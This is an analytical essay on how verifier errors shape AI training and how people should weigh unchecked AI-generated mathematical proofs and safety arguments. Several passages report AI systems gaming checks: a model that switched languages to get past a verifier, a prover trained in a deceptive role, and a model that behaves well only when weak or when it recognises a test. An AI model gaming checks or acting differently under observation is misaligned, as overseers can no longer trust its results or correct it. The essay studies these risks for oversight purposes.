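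Automatic verifiers often reject correct work. Early in one of the training runs that Xu, Li and colleagues studied, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems. When language models rechecked its verdicts, they found no correct attempt on only 35%. The problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected every correct attempt were mostly hard ones, which have few correct attempts to begin with.

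Models can learn to work around a verifier. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier rejected answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese. This does little harm when only the format of the answer changes. But if a verifier rejects a kind of reasoning, the model may learn to stop using it.

### The index J

A correct attempt earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong attempt earns one with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. The difference between these probabilities is

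J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the fraction of correct arguments a verifier rejects, minus the fraction of incorrect arguments it accepts. A verifier that rejects 10% of correct arguments and accepts 5% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.85. One that rejects everything, accepts everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models can write programs that check other AI systems' work, uses J as its main score, expressed as a percentage.

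If the errors are random, they leave the direction of learning alone and shrink its strength by a factor of J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show this with a short formula. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

J × r + false acceptance rate.

The second term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared with one another during training. The model should therefore learn in the right direction but more slowly if J is positive, learn nothing useful if J is zero, and get worse if J is negative.

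Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly agree, with some exceptions. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J about 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

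J also gives equal weight to the two errors, though they may not be equally harmful. In a coding experiment, a model scored 20.8 without verifier errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Another Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, where J is 0. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

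By this index, GPT-5.5 (J = 0.52) would provide a better reward than Claude Opus 4.8 (J = 0.34) on Kong and colleagues' proofs, even though GPT-5.5 rejects almost six times as many valid proofs.

### What a good average can hide

The errors in the formula are random, but a bias against unfamiliar arguments isn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a verifier accepts three kinds of argument at these rates:

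| Kind of argument | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 95% |
| Wrong and familiar | 45% |
| Correct and unfamiliar | 40% |

If nine out of ten correct arguments and all wrong arguments are familiar, the false rejection rate is 10.5% and J is about 0.45, which is better than most of the graders in Kong and colleagues' study achieved. But on some problems the model may be able to produce only a wrong familiar argument and a correct unfamiliar one. The correct argument then earns an average reward of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.45, so training favours the wrong argument.

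A small gap like this compounds if the developer repeatedly retrains the model on whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose the model starts out producing the two arguments equally often. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong arguments by 40/45, so only 24% of the model's arguments on such problems are correct after ten rounds, and only 9% after twenty. The model's overall score could rise the whole time, because it would be getting better at problems with correct familiar solutions. But it would be getting worse at problems that can't yet be solved in a familiar way, where a new method would be most useful.

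Besides accepting more unfamiliar arguments, the developer could help correct unfamiliar work by rejecting more wrong familiar arguments. If the share of wrong familiar arguments that get through fell from 45% to 35%, the correct unfamiliar argument would receive more reward on average than the wrong familiar one, and training would favour it even though the verifier still rejected it 60% of the time.

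### Auditing accepted and rejected answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training run's record of problems, answers and verdicts can't be used to determine whether the verifier has been accepting wrong answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 60 answers out of 100. All 60 might be correct, or 20 of them might exploit a hole in the tests. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the rewards and every later change to the model are the same too. Any alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

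They also prove that no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones. More training data from the same verifier doesn't help, but an audit does, because it adds an independent judgement of whether a particular answer is correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing just some of the accepted answers made wrong answers rarer and correct ones more common.

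Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Their results therefore don't directly concern false rejections, but the same reasoning applies to them. The record would be the same whether none or ten of the 40 rejected answers were correct, so an overseer who audits only accepted answers can't tell how many were wrongly rejected.

Cai and colleagues audit a rule-based checker by sending a random sample of the answers it rejected to a small language model and counting how many verdicts the model reverses. Suppose the checker accepts 800 answers and rejects 1,000, and the model reverses 20 of 100 sampled rejections. That suggests about 200 of the 1,000 rejections were false. If all 800 accepted answers are correct, there are about 1,000 correct answers in total, and the checker rejected about 20% of them.

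Training can then correct for the estimated rate of false rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where false rejections depended on format. When the errors came from a real checker, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method assumes that the first verifier accepts hardly any wrong answers, which is reasonable for a rule-based checker but not for the AI graders in Kong and colleagues' study.

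Appeals work only if the second verifier can recognise correct work that the first one missed. A small language model can recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5, but it may be no better than the first verifier at judging an unfamiliar proof. If both reject a correct proof, the estimated false rejection rate will be too low. Appeals involving unfamiliar proofs need a different kind of verifier, such as a proof assistant or a specialist with about a week to check the proof.

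A random audit may also miss rare kinds of argument. Of the earlier thousand arguments, the verifier rejected 695, and 30 of those were correct. An auditor who checked 20 of the 695 at random would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one of the 30. An auditor who can sort the rejected arguments by how unusual they look and examine more of the unusual ones may have a much better chance. Audits also go out of date, because the model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start of training and again at the end.

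### Training systems to be easier to check

Developers can also leave the verifier's standards unchanged and train the AI system to write arguments that the verifier can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems, in a paper on prover–verifier games. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model earned rewards for solutions that the small model rated as likely to be correct, alternating between a role that required correct solutions and one that required wrong ones.

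As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the solutions the model wrote in its helpful role and worse at judging its deceptive ones. In its helpful role, though, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, possibly because it had little incentive to attempt correct solutions that the small verifier couldn't follow.

School maths is a mild test of this drawback, since every problem has a correct solution in a familiar form. On a problem with no correct solution in a familiar form, such as justifying Dirac's calculations in 1930, a system trained this way would get little reward for a correct argument and might learn to avoid the problem. A developer could instead train one system only for correctness and a second to rewrite its arguments for the verifier. If the second system failed, the original argument would still be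 available to revisit later.

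## Weighing false rejections against false acceptances

Whether an overseer should use an argument depends on how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake and how serious the consequences of each would be. A mathematician who relies on a false lemma can withdraw the paper, but a company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back if its safety argument turns out to be wrong.

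### A threshold for relying on an argument

Let p be the probability that an argument is correct, B the benefit of relying on it if it is correct, and L the loss from relying on it if it isn't. Ignoring the argument brings neither the benefit nor the loss, so its value is zero. The average value of relying on it is

pB − (1 − p)L,

which is more than zero when

p > L/(L + B).

An overseer who rejects a correct argument misses out on B, and one who accepts an incorrect argument loses L. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to L.

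Suppose an unchecked lemma would save a number theorist a month of work. If the lemma is false, she will lose a month on a paper she then has to withdraw. L equals B, so the threshold is 0.5, and she should use the lemma if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Now suppose a company has an argument that its new model is safe to publish, and publishing an unsafe model would do 99 times as much harm as publishing a safe one would do good. The threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If p is 0.95, publishing is worth 0.95B − 0.05 × 99B, an average loss of 4B. The company would therefore be reckless to act on a safety argument with a 95% chance of being correct, even though the number theorist would be foolish to ignore a lemma with the same chance.

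Even a formal proof may not meet the company's threshold, because p must account for every step from the theorem to the decision. If there is a 3% chance that the formal statement omits an important danger, the company can be at most about 97% confident in the argument, however reliable the proof assistant is.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. The number theorist doesn't need to, since she would do the same thing whether p was 0.7 or 0.9. But the company's decision depends on whether p is 0.98 or 0.995, and few people can reliably tell those apart. When the threshold is that high, an overseer's overconfidence is a large part of the risk.

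### What an overseer can learn from a rejection

A verifier's rejection should lower p, but the size of the drop depends on how well the verifier recognises correct arguments of that kind. Suppose again that 30% of arguments are correct and that the verifier accepts 5% of the incorrect ones. If s is the share of correct arguments it recognises, the probability that a rejected argument is correct is

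0.3(1 − s) / (0.3(1 − s) + 0.7 × 0.95).

| Share of correct arguments recognised | Chance that a rejected argument is correct | Chance that an accepted argument is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 89% |
| 30% | 24% | 72% |

The overseer starts at 30% in both rows. It learns a lot from the rejection in the first row but little in the second, where the probability falls only to 24%. A rejection is weak evidence when the verifier lacks the expertise to judge the argument, unless the verifier can point to an error.

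Neither figure would justify using the lemma, since both are below 0.5. They matter more for deciding whether to check it again. If a second, fully reliable check takes time c, it is worth doing when pB is greater than c. With a month of about 20 working days at stake, the number theorist should be willing to spend nearly five days checking a rejected lemma if p is 24%, but less than one day if p is 4%.

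A confirmed error changes the calculation if it is fatal, unlike the slips in de Branges's manuscript. Suppose that a specialist confirms a fatal false step in 60% of incorrect arguments and, by mistake, in 1% of correct ones. An argument in which the specialist confirms such a step then has less than a 1% chance of being correct. The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw preprints in October was evidence of this kind, but GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict of "a serious hallucination" was not.

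### Repeated attempts and large numbers

So far the calculation favours giving rejected arguments a second chance, but incorrect arguments would get second chances too. If an incorrect argument has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one will pass about 64% of the time.

Suppose an AI system produces correct arguments for 30% of the problems it attempts and wrong arguments for the rest. The verifier accepts 90% of correct arguments and 5% of wrong ones. If the system submits one argument per problem, 89% of the accepted arguments are correct. If it submits up to 20 per problem and its developer publishes the first one accepted, the verifier accepts an argument for practically every problem the system can solve, but also for 64% of the others, so only 40% of the published arguments are correct. A number theorist should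 use a published lemma in the first case but not in the second, even though the same verifier accepted it in both.

To bring the chance of a false acceptance over 20 independent attempts back to 5%, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.26% of wrong arguments. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a repeated mistake will usually fail for the same reason each time. Revision is more dangerous than repetition because a system that learns why each attempt failed can keep changing the argument until the verifier misses the mistake.

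AI laboratories make so many attempts that even a low false acceptance rate per attempt can matter. OpenAI says that about 10,000 agents were working at once in the group that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean checked the result, so the false acceptance rate per attempt was presumably tiny. A language model grading that many attempts would have been much more likely to accept a wrong proof.

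OpenAI also gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that required a proof and other groups versions that required a disproof. This split can expose a bad verifier with little effort, because if a verifier accepts arguments for two contradictory claims, at least one acceptance must be false. However, the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem are not quite opposites, because the ones that require a breakdown allow an outside force on the fluid and the ones that require smooth flow do not.

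A developer can also choose which problems to publish results for. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant enough. If a model produced 4,000 wrong arguments and a checker accepted 5% of them, the developer would have 200 apparent solutions without having solved anything. OpenAI's checks may have been far better, but a reader can't estimate the number of false acceptances without knowing the number of attempts.

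The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had asked for this number a week before the release. Its nine members, including Witten, Vakil and Timothy Gowers, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions, according to AGMAI's page *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once say how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published statistics on attempts but not the prompts, which AGMAI had also requested.

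Even when each author submits only once, a large number of wrong submissions lowers the share of accepted arguments that are correct. Suppose 9,000 more wrong arguments reach the verifier, alongside the original 300 correct and 700 wrong ones. The verifier still accepts 270 correct arguments, but it also accepts 485 wrong ones, so only 36% of what it accepts is correct. To get back to 89%, it would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

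Mathematicians expected this before the autumn releases. A working group of 16 researchers warned in its *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that AI is putting increasing pressure on the review system. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, points out in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that inaccurate drafts take little effort to produce and that their errors are likely to spread as people build on them.

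These are good reasons to reduce false acceptances, but an overseer can do that without insisting on familiar forms. An editor with too many manuscripts can reduce the reading by considering only well-written papers from known authors, but may still accept many that are wrong. If the editor asks for a Lean certificate instead, they will accept far fewer wrong theorems and have no reason to care whether the ideas look strange.

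### Who should decide what the errors cost

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about who should choose the values of L and B. Richard Rudner claimed in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid choosing them. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

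Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people act on it. He added that a scientific claim bears on many decisions with different stakes, so no single value can describe the harm of getting it wrong.

The exponential time hypothesis illustrates Jeffrey's point. It sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October. A student who looks for faster algorithms because of the announcement risks wasting a summer, while a research group that abandons a long programme built on the hypothesis risks losing years of work. The student and the group can reasonably agree on how likely the disproof is to be correct and still act differently.

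Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is correct, and has therefore decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. The reply is clever but not very damaging, because a scientist can report a rough probability and say how rough it is.

The philosopher Heather Douglas made a more practical case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and reported different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who calls these cancerous will raise more false alarms but miss fewer cancers than one who calls them harmless. Researchers make many small choices between these two errors before they give a decision-maker a probability.

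AI proof graders make similar choices whenever an author leaves out a step. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected far more valid proofs than Claude Opus 4.8 but accepted far fewer invalid ones. At those rates, if half the proofs are valid, GPT-5.5 is the better grader for an overseer whose L is more than about half of B, and Claude Opus 4.8 is better for other overseers.

Jeffrey's division of labour works well when the verifier is a proof assistant, because a proof assistant applies the same rules whatever the stakes. When the verifiers are graders or referees, the overseer should tell them in advance which error is worse and ask them to give reasons for their verdicts.

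An overseer who doesn't bear the losses will also tend to set the threshold too low. Suppose relying on an unchecked result brings a benefit of B if it is correct and does damage of 9B if it isn't. The right threshold is 0.9. A company that gets the whole benefit but suffers only a ninth of the damage will act as if the threshold were 0.5. AGMAI raises a similar concern when it urges laboratories not to use mathematical results as marketing while ignoring the harm to mathematicians.

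Leaving the choice to mathematicians has a similar problem in the other direction, because they lose time when a wrong proof circulates, while the people who would have used a correct theorem may never find out that they lost one. According to Vedomosti, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would probably have died without knowing the answer. A rule written only to save referees' time would not account for what he would have lost without that answer.

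### Provisional acceptance as a third verdict

Overseers can often change L instead of just estimating it. The company with the new model could keep the weights private, run the model on its own servers and switch it off if something goes wrong. Suppose its tests would catch 98% of failures in time, and that switching the model off would cost only as much as B. The average loss from a wrong argument falls from 99B to

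0.02 × 99B + 0.98 × B = 2.96B,

and the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.75. If the cautious release brings only half the benefit, the threshold is about 0.86, still far below 0.99.

Provisional acceptance can therefore be reasonable when full acceptance isn't. Earlier mathematicians managed it in different ways, for example by writing an unproved hypothesis into a theorem. An overseer of AI results needs five things:

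1. a mark on the result that shows which checks it has passed and which it hasn't;
2. a limited use that the overseer can reverse;
3. a test that could refute the result;
4. a record of everything that depends on it;
5. a date for reviewing it.

The first two keep L small, and the third makes it possible to discover a mistake. The fourth lets people know what to withdraw when the test fails. The fifth is there because people are bad at returning to old decisions unprompted.

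Kim could meet most of these conditions if he used OpenAI's special case of the Hodge conjecture. He could write "assuming the theorem" at the start of each result, keep a list of those results, and set a date to look again. His work is in pure mathematics, so withdrawing it would harm few people besides him and his readers.

A test that could refute OpenAI's theorem is harder to find. The Hodge conjecture claims that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Finding the smaller shapes in one example would support the theorem a little. Failing to find them would prove almost nothing, because they might exist but be too complicated to find. Kim would have to look for an error in the proof itself, which perhaps nobody understands yet. The best available test is probably to try to formalise the proof, which could show him the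 exact step that nobody can justify.

### Marks and records in current practice

AGMAI based its September recommendations on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI wants the author to follow the usual route of preprint, journal and talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI asks the laboratory to formalise as much of the proof as possible and to state clearly how much it has formalised, for example everything except some standard results from the literature.

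This is a much more useful mark than "verified" or "unverified", because a reader can see which part still needs checking. AGMAI also wants laboratories to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no laboratory controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. OpenAI put its October manuscripts on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with its own procedure for revisions.

AGMAI's recommendations cover how laboratories should release results but offer little guidance on when other people may rely on them. In particular, they do not include recording what depends on an unchecked result. Lean tracks these dependencies automatically for formal proofs, but in ordinary papers authors have to record them by hand. Complexity theorists have long written "assuming the exponential time hypothesis" where they need it, so if OpenAI's disproof holds, readers will be able to find the theorems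 that relied on the hypothesis.

Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has started *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), a public site for recording the status of AI proofs. Mathematicians can report gaps, propose repairs or certify that an argument seems correct, so that others can see what has been checked, what has failed and what remains uncertain. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to open problems in group theory there without checking every detail. He regards this as part of the experiment, because a reader who finds an error also learns something useful.

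Posting unchecked proofs adds to the volume that the *Leiden Declaration* warns about. But a proof clearly marked as unchecked, on a site for such work, does less damage than the same proof in a journal queue, where it takes up a referee's time without warning. The site still depends on people to read the proofs and update their status pages. Unless it also records unsuccessful attempts to check a proof, one that nobody has opened will look the same as one that three specialists have failed to understand.

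### The dispute over the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October and gave the proof only to a committee of five physicists. According to the announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes, the model produced a written proof on 9 September, and the formalisation was finished on 16 October.

At first the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones, and promised to publish the Lean code afterwards. They published it a week later but withheld the 1,147 written pages. On 25 November, after much criticism, they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew about.

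Douglas and colleagues still think that checking first was valuable. Besides the weakness in the first formal theorem, they found that the submission did not properly credit the research it built on. They would prefer a short, fixed delay, so that readers receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds new papers. But they concluded that a group that applies such a policy shouldn't set it. They want physicists to discuss it openly, preferably through a professional society, and have promised not to delay releases in the meantime.

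Peter Woit of Columbia University, who blogs about mathematics and physics, objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the secrecy prevented anyone from challenging OpenAI's claims for a month. A commenter there rejects the comparison with arXiv, arguing that the committee's policy was more like publishing extraordinary titles and abstracts while holding back the papers.

Woit and the commenter are right about the central problem. People could believe and repeat the result once OpenAI announced it, but nobody outside the company could test the formal proof for two weeks or the written proof for a month. That fails the third condition for provisional acceptance. A short delay would have been much easier to defend if OpenAI had also delayed its announcement.

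The delay also achieved less than the committee hoped. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. Expert assessment doesn't require secrecy, either. On the same day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published another result, the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, without delay and asked a group of experts, including the people who had proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain it.

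The committee did better than OpenAI in one respect, because it identified the known flaws in the material it released on 25 November. Readers of those files can tell when an item is unassessed and where to start looking for problems, which most readers of the October manuscripts could not do.

### The Clay Institute's waiting period

The Clay Mathematics Institute sets a much higher standard for awarding its million-dollar prize. On 22 November, a day after the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the Riemann proof, Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk. If a suitable journal published the proof in 2027, Clay could not award the prize before 2029.

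The threshold rule explains this caution. Paying for a wrong proof would be very embarrassing for Clay, and the money would be hard to recover. Waiting two more years does little harm to mathematics, because anyone can use the theorem in the meantime. L is large compared with B, so Clay should demand near certainty. A number theorist who refused to use the theorem until 2029 would be applying a standard designed for deciding when to award a prize.

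The waiting period is evidence that a proof is correct only if someone looks for errors during it. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct, and a serious search would find an error half the time if there were one. After one unsuccessful search, the probability that the proof is correct rises to 75%. If nobody looks for two years, it stays at 60%. Clay's requirement that mathematicians generally accept a proof helps, since acceptance usually means that some of them have studied it.

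Clay's procedure depends on somebody seeking publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, so it has less reason to make its manuscript acceptable to a journal. A solved problem could then stay labeled "Unsolved" for a long time. "Solution under review" would be a more accurate label.

### Judging by results

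An overseer can sometimes test a proposal's outcome instead of judging the argument for it. Such a test was available in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for better ways to make other AI systems behave as intended. If an agent proposes a training method, researchers can train a model with it and measure what happens, whether or not the agent's reasoning makes sense to them.

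Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a measure in 2023 that shows how such a test can work. They wanted to know how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor that makes mistakes. They compared three scores: the weak supervisor's own, the strong model's after learning from that supervisor, and the strong model's after learning from correct answers. The share of the gap that the method recovers is

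(score with weak supervisor − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60, the strong model scores 75 after learning from it, and the same model could have scored 80 with correct answers, the method has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75%. A method that recovers 75% of the gap is more useful than one that recovers 20%, even if its justification is bizarre and the other's is elegant.

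Stokes and Heaviside had the same advantage when they compared their calculations with measurements. A false rejection is also easy to undo in this setting because the agent can rerun the experiment.

Repeated attempts are still a danger. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, an agent that tries 20 of them will probably find one that passes. Researchers can hold back a second test that the agent has never used. A method that passed the first test by luck has only a 5% chance of passing the second, so the chance that any of the 20 passes both is again about 5%.

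Outcomes provide much weaker evidence when the claim concerns the distant future. Suppose a company claims that a model will not work against its overseers even after it has gained far more responsibility. The company can run 1,000 trials, and the model may behave well in all of them. By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or as many as 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Even that bound assumes that the later tasks resemble the trials. A model that behaves well only while it has little power, or only when it recognises a test, would produce the same 1,000 successes.

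Provisional acceptance helps little here. If the company's tests would catch only half of the failures in time, the average loss from a wrong safety argument is still 50B and the threshold is 0.98, hardly lower than before. The company has to find stronger evidence, give the model less responsibility, or risk rejecting a correct argument. With losses this large, that risk is often justified.

Experiments can still test parts of such a claim. For example, researchers can check whether a monitoring system detects a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Success would support one step in the safety argument but not the others.

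### How provisional acceptance turns into reliance

The greatest weakness of provisional acceptance is that people stop treating it as provisional. Authors who cite a conditional theorem leave out the condition, and specialists who could prove an announced result move on to something else, as Jaffe and Quinn feared. AI may put many more such theorems into circulation at once, and their uncertainties compound. If five unchecked lemmas each have an independent 80% chance of being correct, it might be reasonable to use any one of them, but a proof that needs all five has only about a 33% chance of being sound. An author who had forgotten that the lemmas were unchecked would have no reason to calculate that risk.

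In a deployed AI system, the cost of going back can also grow. The company that ran its new model on its own servers could at first switch it off at a cost of B. After two years, hospitals and banks may have built their systems around the model and let their older ones lapse. If switching it off now costs 20B, the average loss from a wrong safety argument is

0.02 × 99B + 0.98 × 20B = 21.58B,

and the threshold has risen from 0.75 to about 0.96. An argument with an 80% chance of being correct was good enough at the start and no longer is. Nobody has found anything wrong with it, and nobody has made a new decision to rely on it more heavily.

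A review date doesn't help if reliance on the result continues by default, because a busy overseer will let it continue. It is safer to let permission to rely on the result expire unless someone renews it, and to ask before renewing who has tried to refute the result, what now depends on it, and how much work and disruption withdrawing it would cause. The absence of known problems is weak evidence if nobody has looked for them.

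Automatic expiry will sometimes remove a correct result because no specialist had time to examine it. That may be too strict for a lemma in number theory, whose author could keep the words "assuming the theorem" for as long as necessary. If hospitals will depend on a model, the company should plan its withdrawal before the first hospital signs up, while switching back is still easy.
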